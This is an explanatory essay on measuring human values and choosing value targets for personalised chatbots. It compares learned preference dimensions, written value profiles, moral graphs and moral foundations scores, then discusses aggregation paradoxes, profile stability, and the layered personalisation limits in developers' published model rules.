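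They compared the profiles with other kinds of information by measuring how much each one reduced the decoder's prediction error. Suppose the average error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the person's past ratings and 0.85 with only the profile. The ratings provide 0.20 units of useful information and the profile provides 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the useful information in the ratings.

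Across four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the raw ratings. Three contained real people's ratings, on political questions, hate speech and toxic conversations. In the fourth, the "raters" were values and duties that GPT-4 had named, so it is weaker evidence about people. Encoder quality mattered. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro helped on all four datasets, but those written by two smaller models did not help on the one about toxic conversations.

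Demographic details such as age, gender and ethnicity usually added very little. The exception was the political survey, where they predicted answers better than the profiles did, mainly because the demographic details included party affiliation. Using both generally worked best.

The raw ratings were the most informative of all, which seems to conflict with the finding by Barreto and colleagues that GPT-4o could not learn from examples in a prompt. But the tasks were very different. Someone's answers about immigration suggest their answers about welfare, and a language model has been trained on enough text to make that connection, but ordinary text doesn't connect a liking for adverbs with a dislike of synonyms. Sorensen and colleagues had also trained their decoder for the task, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini had only a prompt.

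Written profiles can also show how many kinds of people a task involves. Sorensen and colleagues picked a few profiles and assigned each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. For toxicity and politics, two shared profiles kept more than half of the useful information, and eight worked about as well as giving each person their own profile. Eight worked much less well for hate speech and moral judgements. The number of dimensions a developer needs may therefore depend on the kind of request.

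Profiles written in words are attractive mainly because people can read them. To check that the profiles meant what they appeared to mean, the researchers asked Gemini to match two profiles with two sets of predicted answers. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For instance, the decoder predicted that someone who puts the collective good first would very probably call it immoral to refuse a vaccine. A user could read such a profile and correct it before a chatbot relies on it.

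A readable profile can still be wrong. Several values may explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick just one. If Marta rates replies about family duty highly, the encoder might describe her as traditional when she is just close to her father. The mistake could then affect advice on topics she has never rated. Some people may also object to a system that infers their values at all, and the researchers suggest that letting people write their own profiles may be better.

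### Values in a particular situation

Learned weights and written profiles both describe one person across many situations. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman start instead from the situation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they build a shared target that they call a moral graph.

They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second consideration reveals a value. Single words such as "authority" are too vague by this standard, and the researchers say the same of the broad motives that moral psychologists study, such as purity. Their participants gave more specific alternatives, such as helping a person find wiser,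 more experienced people in their life.

They tested the idea on 500 Americans with three requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how the chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made and what had mattered in them. It then summarised the answer on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

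To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second and recorded the context in which it applied, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, to find the leading values for each context. In PageRank, an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked card, so a value can lead even if most people didn't vote for it directly.

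The process took a typical participant 15 minutes, and 89.1% felt that it represented them well. Participants approved cards written for other requests about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply beyond the situation that prompted them. But they had shown each participant the cards most similar to that person's own value, which could have made the two rates similar.

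Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories, and a persuasive story could make almost any change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They had not yet trained a model on the graph. In Marta's case, a chatbot could use the graph to work out what to attend to when someone asks about an ailing parent, but not to learn how she differs from Jonas.

### How the approaches compare

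Nobody seems to have tested learned dimensions or inferred written profiles against moral foundations or Schwartz scores for the same people. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the approaches. The table compares what each approach requires of users, what users can check, and how well it carries over to new situations.

| Approach | What each person supplies | What the person can check | Evidence on new situations |
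|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation or Schwartz scores | 21 to 57 questionnaire answers | Scores on named values | Scores predict opinions on many issues, but only moderately |
| Learned dimensions | About 4 to 50 choices | Weights on axes without fixed names | Good for new replies to similar requests, weak across questionnaires |
| Written value profiles | A set of past ratings, or a description | A text that the person can edit | Good for new questions of the same kind |
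| Moral graph | A 15-minute interview with votes | Values cards and the votes behind them | Suggestive, with no trained model |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that prompts naming the two or so Schwartz values most relevant to a request matched users' priorities better than prompts with demographic details or a written summary of all 19 values. A long description of Marta may therefore be less useful than one sentence about what matters to her in the decision at hand.

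In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model estimated people's Schwartz values from their casual conversations with a chatbot. Its estimates correlated at about 0.58 with their questionnaire scores. When people compared the two results without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire described them better. The model did poorly on values that had never come up in conversation. This favours questionnaires, which ask about every value on the list, but both results were sets of Schwartz scores, so the study did not test the questionnaire against a free-form description.

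Shenfeld and colleagues compared learned weights with instructions that PRISM participants had written for their own chatbots. Replies that followed the instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time, and replies based on weights learned from five choices did so 76.7% of the time. But language models imitating the participants made the choices and judged the replies, so the real participants might have disagreed.

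Transfer is the hardest test. Psychological values should do best on it, since their theory holds that people keep the same priorities across situations. The best evidence for learned dimensions comes from a system by Xu and colleagues that condensed each person's answers to the World Values Survey into 32 numbers. It predicted British and American respondents' other answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than a model that had all the same answers in its prompt. It could also choose which questions to ask, and it kept 94% of the benefit after asking only 6% of the questionnaire. But when the researchers reused the system on a different questionnaire, knowing people's general beliefs about the world improved predictions of their opinions on medicine, science and risk by only 2 points.

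A developer could also combine the approaches. Barreto and colleagues point out that it is easy to add hand-made features to the learned ones, so one axis could be a benevolence score and training could find the rest. The benevolence axis would then have a name, but Marta's weight on it would still be ambiguous. If φ₁ is benevolence and φ₂ is a learned feature, then for any number c,

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ = (w₁ − cw₂)φ₁ + w₂(φ₂ + cφ₁).

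Training could mix some benevolence into the learned feature and lower her benevolence weight to match, without changing any predictions. The developer could treat the weight as a measure of how much she cares about benevolence only if the learned features were kept free of it.

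## Choosing targets for individuals, groups and populations

Even with a perfect measurement of Marta's values, choosing a value target for her chatbot would require a moral argument about how to use her scores.

### From description to prescription

A developer can't conclude that Marta's chatbot should put benevolence first just because Marta does. The conclusion needs a further premise, such as "a chatbot should act on its user's priorities when the decision is hers to make". That premise is plausible when Marta asks whether to move home to look after her father, but it doesn't apply when she asks how to get him to sign over his house, because that decision is his. No questionnaire can establish such premises, because they concern what AI systems owe to their users and to everybody else.

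In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that people's beliefs and choices can be mistaken, so an AI cannot become ethical just by learning from them. Somebody still has to decide whose data to use and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel also thinks designers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices, even those that most of a society approves of. For example, a country's high average score on authority would not justify an AI that helped officials punish their critics.

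Gabriel also distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can all differ. Marta might tell her chatbot to find jobs abroad, while intending to compare them with jobs near her father. Her past choices might show that she always goes home, though she would choose differently if she knew his prognosis. Some third option might be better for her own health. A moral foundations profile comes closest to values, but Gabriel defines alignment with values as the AI doing what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society sees it. Marta's report that she cares about authority is very different from her view of how a machine ought to behave.

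Surveys still matter on Gabriel's account. He thinks it could be sensible to align AI with a community's moral beliefs even if there are no objective moral facts, since shared values help people cooperate and would rule out many malicious uses. But people reasonably disagree about morality, and someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else by argument alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way of choosing principles, and borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks can accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, one person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because they believe rights promote welfare.

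Human rights are more useful for setting limits on an AI than for guiding its advice. Rights against violence have wide support, but they only rule actions out, so a chatbot can't use them to weigh an ailing father's needs against a career. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement on principles can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially over what those principles meant.

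Such limits have to be separate from the distance formula. Suppose an AI assistant could please its user by reading a colleague's private messages. That action misses the user's target by 1 on care and matches it on the other five foundations, so its distance is 1. A respectful alternative that misses by 0.5 on all six has a distance of √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22, so the formula ranks it below reading the messages. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist being added up in this way. A developer who wants the AI to respect privacy has to exclude the first action before comparing any distances.

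People other than the user also matter. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) cites later work in which Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Marta's father has a claim on how her chatbot advises her about his care, even though he has never filled in a questionnaire for it.

### Whether loyalty, authority and purity belong in a target

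*When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) argues that morality in most cultures covers much more than harm, rights and justice, and that conservatives have moral concerns which liberals do not recognise as moral at all. Researchers had long defined morality by those three concerns. On that definition, conservative opposition to social justice programmes looked immoral, and psychologists explained it by motives such as a wish to see one's own group dominate. In Haidt and Graham's account, fairness and related virtues make up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth for conservatives.

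Some years later, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, a review of a paper by other researchers, Haidt objected to fractions such as "a fifth of the moral domain". He wrote that care and fairness support most of morality for nearly everybody in the West, and that the theory does not treat all the foundations as equally important. A developer who weights every foundation equally in the distance formula makes the assumption that Haidt rejected.

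In a review of Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* (2012), the psychologist John Jost asks why some people feel that it is morally good to obey authority, favour their own group and maintain purity while others are sceptical, and why some think it acceptable to mistreat gay and lesbian couples.

Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014) then tested a rival explanation in *Another Look at Moral Foundations Theory*, using two established traits. Authoritarianism combines submission to authority with hostility toward people who break conventions. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. They found that these traits statistically mediate the differences between liberals and conservatives. Suppose conservatives score 0.6 points higher than liberals on the authority foundation and 1 point higher on authoritarianism.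 If each point of authoritarianism goes with 0.5 points on the authority foundation among people with the same politics, authoritarianism accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 points. Kugler and colleagues attributed conservatives' higher scores on loyalty, authority and purity to authoritarianism, and linked those three concerns to hostility toward other groups and support for discrimination. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) similarly found that loyalty, authority and purity correlated with authoritarianism and a belief that the world is dangerous, while care and fairness correlated with views on equality.

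This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Authoritarianism scales include questions about valuing obedience, so some overlap with the authority foundation is built in. A mediation analysis of a single survey also cannot show which trait came first. The link with prejudice is an average, so many people may be loyal to their own group without disliking others. The evidence still undermines the assumption that a higher score on a binding foundation is morally harmless, but correlations cannot settle whether loyalty is a virtue.

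The two views imply different targets. If Haidt and Graham are right, an AI that ignores loyalty, authority and purity serves one political camp's morality and treats everyone else's as an error. If Jost is right, an AI that includes them may end up defending obedience and exclusion. Either way, a developer who leaves them out is implicitly choosing to keep the model's existing tendencies, because dimensions missing from the formula have no influence on training. The models that Kirgis tested were more lenient than Americans about violations of all three.

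A better approach is to ask whose life the value governs. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A chatbot following it could use a person's high purity score to help them keep a religious diet or plan a chaste courtship, and still refuse to help a landlord turn away a gay couple. Some cases remain hard, such as how strictly parents should raise their children or what a religious school may demand of its staff, and people disagree about what counts as harm. But this rule is more defensible than including or excluding a foundation for every request. Applying it requires facts about the request that a profile does not contain.

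### A profile for each user, each group or everyone

A separate profile for each user suits decisions that are the user's to make. Marta bears most of the consequences if her chatbot puts her father first, and she can object. The drawbacks are that she has to answer many questions and her scores are noisy.

A decision that several people share cannot be settled by giving each person a separate profile. A hospital that uses an AI to order its waiting list needs one rule for all patients, since giving each patient an assistant with that patient's own priorities would only reproduce their disagreement. A single target is also easier for outsiders to inspect. But people with very different profiles must be able to accept it, and averaging their profiles does not guarantee that they can.

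Group profiles look like a sensible compromise, but they often gain little. Suppose a country has two equally large regions that average 3.5 and 2.5 on authority, and that scores within each region have a standard deviation of 0.9. A single national target of 3.0 misses people by a typical

√(0.9² + 0.5²) = 1.03 points.

Regional targets reduce the error only by about an eighth, to 0.9, even though the regions differ by a full point, because most of the disagreement is between people in the same region. Everyone also belongs to several groups, so someone has to decide whether Marta's region, religion or generation counts. If a person has broken with the chosen group, the AI steers them back toward the values they rejected.

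Averages work worst as targets when opinion splits into camps, as in the earlier case where half of a population scores 1 on authority and half scores 5. Suppose each person will accept only a chatbot within 1.5 points of their own score. A developer who minimises the mean squared distance from people's scores will choose the average, 3, which is 2 points from every score, so nobody will accept the chatbot. A target of 5 would satisfy half the population, and letting people choose their own targets would satisfy everyone.

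When the town has to share one system, the midpoint might still be the fairest choice, since both camps give up the same amount. The developer has to argue openly that this is fair, because being the average does not make the midpoint fair.

### Combining several people's profiles

The obvious alternative to the mean is the median, the middle score when scores are put in order. It is harder to shift by exaggerating. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 on authority, so the mean and the median are both 3. If the third person reports a 5 instead, the mean rises to 3.33, closer to what that person really wants, but the median stays at 3. On a single dimension, the median also wins or ties a majority vote against any other score if people prefer targets closer to their own scores.

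With several dimensions the median can go badly wrong. Three neighbours share an assistant, and each wants it to emphasise a different one of three concerns. With 1 for full emphasis and 0 for none, their profiles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On every dimension, two of the three want a 0, so the median profile is (0, 0, 0), an assistant that ignores all three concerns. Its straight-line distance from each neighbour is 1. The mean profile is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its distance from each of them is

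√((⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)²) = 0.82.

All three prefer the mean. Taking the majority's view on each dimension separately has produced a result that the same people would unanimously reject.

Whether the mean or the median is the better target depends on how the developer measures distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute gaps, the median is still 1 away from each neighbour, but the mean is ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓, or 1.33, away, so all three now prefer the median. To choose a target, the developer would need to know which distance measure better reflects how dissatisfied people are with an assistant that misses their profile, and a questionnaire can't show this.

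The median also depends on how the axes are drawn. If the three original scores are x, y and z, we can also describe the same neighbours with three new axes at right angles to one another.

| New axis | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | Neighbour 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y + z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x − y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x + y − 2z | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The only profile with those three medians is (½, ½, 0). The median profile previously gave no weight to any of the three concerns and now favours the first two neighbours over the third, although nobody has changed their mind. The mean stays at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) whichever axes the developer uses. The choice of axes matters in practice because psychologists disagree about whether loyalty, authority and purity are three dimensions or one, and dimensions learned from preference data can be rotated freely. One remedy is to choose the profile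 with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone, which does not depend on rotation. In this example, that profile is the mean.

Voting on whole profiles avoids having to choose axes but creates a different problem. Suppose the neighbours start from the mean profile and vote on one proposed change at a time, each always preferring the profile closer to their own. The table shows each neighbour's distance from four profiles.

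| Profile | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | Neighbour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| (1, 0, ½) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neighbours 1 and 2 vote to replace the mean with (½, ½, 0). Neighbours 1 and 3 then vote for (1, 0, ½), and neighbours 2 and 3 vote for (0, 0, 0). Everyone has voted sincerely, yet three majority decisions have led from the mean to a profile that all three neighbours think is worse. They would now vote unanimously to return to the mean, and the cycle could start again.

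In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) showed that if every option loses a majority vote to some other option, majority votes can cycle through the whole space, leading from any point to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that such cycles should generally be expected when there are several dimensions. Whoever decides which proposals come to a vote, and in what order, can then largely decide the outcome. A company could let its users vote on every amendment to a value profile and still get the profile it wanted by choosing the amendments.

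In response to McKelvey, Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time. This stops the cycle, but the neighbours would end up at (0, 0, 0), a profile they all rank below the mean. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a series of votes toward the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible procedures will probably end somewhere in the middle. That is reassuring for a population with most people near the middle, but in the town split between 1 and 5, it would lead back to a target that nobody accepts.

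### How long a stored profile stays accurate

A profile that fits a person today may not fit them in two years, and researchers disagree about how much moral foundation scores change. For *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2016), Kevin Smith and colleagues surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They found that people's scores varied substantially over time, and that this variation did little to explain changes in their political attitudes. They also found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

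Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal and later published his review. His main objection was that the first survey had only two questions for each foundation. In data from 28,596 volunteers, he found an average reliability of 0.74 for the standard six questions, 0.71 for a four-question version, and 0.53 for the two questions used with the twins. Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-question versions. But the four-question versions included the same two questions, so the scores would correlate even if the answers were random. When Haidt generated four columns of random digits, the average of the first two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

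Low reliability makes stable people look changeable. If nobody's morals changed at all, the expected correlation between the two surveys would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61.

A modest correlation between the surveys would therefore be poor evidence of real change, and Haidt concluded that the study shows nothing about stability. His objection is convincing, but it gives no evidence that scores are stable. He is also defending his own theory, and his reliability estimates come from volunteers on a website, not from the twins.

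In a follow-up study, *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) used repeated surveys of the same people and found that political ideology predicted later moral foundations better than the foundations predicted later ideology. If ideology does shape moral foundations, a user's profile may change because a party has changed its position.

Haidt himself expects some real change. He writes that people may become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country, or more willing to endorse authority after having children. On either side's account, a developer should date each profile and repeat the questions from time to time.

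Knowing what to do with the new answers is harder. With a reliability of 0.74, the difference between an unchanged person's scores at two sittings has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.26), or 0.72 of the standard deviation between people. If Marta's purity score falls by half the standard deviation between people, the developer can't tell whether she has changed her mind or answered a few questions differently. The developer would probably learn more by asking her whether something important has happened, such as her father's death, than by giving her a second questionnaire.

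The chatbot may also cause the change. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies the effects of personalised models over time, cites research showing that people defer to moral advice from AI, though not blindly. If Marta's chatbot stresses duty to family because her profile emphasises it, she may come to care more about duty to family. Her next questionnaire answers will then match the chatbot better, and the developer may take this as evidence that the original profile was right.

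### Limits on personalisation

Before public chatbots such as ChatGPT had become personalised, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues anticipated some of these problems in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). They warned that personalised models could reinforce people's biases, essentialise their identities and narrow the information they see. They returned to the subject in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

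A target profile can contribute to all three. A chatbot that adapts its account of the evidence to a user's values will confirm what that user already believes, as with the two sisters who disagreed about foetal pain. A profile inferred from nationality or religion treats a person as a typical member of a group. Someone with a purity score of 1.5 may never encounter the arguments that move people with a score of 4.5, and so will be baffled by a colleague's objection to a new medical technology that they could otherwise have understood without being persuaded.

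Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier policy framework that allows personalisation within limits. National and international rules set the outer limits, organisations may add further restrictions, and users tailor the model within what is left. This arrangement also deals with the harmful output that faithful training on some value profiles can produce. For example, a user who prizes power would get ambitious advice but no help with blackmail.

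The framework leaves the content of the outer tiers open, so the dispute over loyalty, authority and purity recurs there. For example, a rule against helping landlords discriminate overrides some users' sincere moral convictions. The rule may well be right, but its defenders can't call it neutral between value profiles. They have to argue, as Gabriel does for human rights, that people with different convictions have good reasons to accept it.

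### What developers let users change

Chatbots now commonly offer personalisation, and leading developers publish rules limiting it. The two best-known documents both arrange these rules in layers, much as Kirk and colleagues proposed.

Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, businesses that build products on Claude can adjust or restrict its default behaviour within Anthropic's policies, and users can adjust it further within the limits those businesses set. Claude should be warier of requests that unlock unusual behaviour than of requests for more caution. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. That supports following Marta's priorities when she asks about her father, although Claude should also consider her long-term wellbeing.

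Honesty is much less adjustable. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite. A user whose profile put kindness far above honesty could not get Claude to sincerely tell her that a bad poem was good, though she could ask it to play a character who does. On contested political topics such as abortion, Claude may discuss the arguments but by default does not share its own opinion. It would therefore help Marta and Ruth reason from their different views of the foetus without adopting either. One reason Anthropic gives for this restraint is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could make opinion more uniform.

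The constitution also lists values, including privacy, political freedom, the rule of law and animal welfare, for Claude to weigh when deciding whether to help with a risky request. The list is explicitly unordered and has no weights. This is close to the opposite of a target profile, because Anthropic relies on the model's judgement in each case.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegality and attempts to undermine the priority order of instructions. The model may adjust defaults such as tone and style based on hints in the conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity change only if the user explicitly asks, so that they don't drift without the user noticing.

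That distinction matters for value profiles. If a system infers from Marta's chats that she is traditional, it could presumably use a more formal tone under OpenAI's rules, but it should not change what it tells her about the evidence on working mothers. If she fills in a questionnaire and asks the chatbot to argue from her values, that is much closer to an explicit instruction. Users can even steer the model's point of view this way, within the safety limits. Inferred profiles are more convenient than questionnaires, but the Model Spec gives users a reason to prefer profiles they have seen and approved.

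OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It cannot avoid doing some of this, because its hard rules apply to everyone and its defaults apply to users who never change them, as many probably do not.

Published rules also do not fully determine the values a model expresses to users. In Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), researchers analysed 300,000 conversations and compressed thousands of expressed values into four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. They used these axes to compare Claude models with one another and across languages. Such a comparison can reveal that people who write in different languages get a different balance of values without having chosen the difference.

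The companies also decide who writes the outer limits. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and the company collects public comments, but its staff approve the final text. Anthropic says that people outside the company and several Claude models contributed to its constitution, which covers its general-access models but not some built for specialised uses. Users of either company's chatbot can adjust much of its behaviour, but they have no vote on the limits that apply to everyone.
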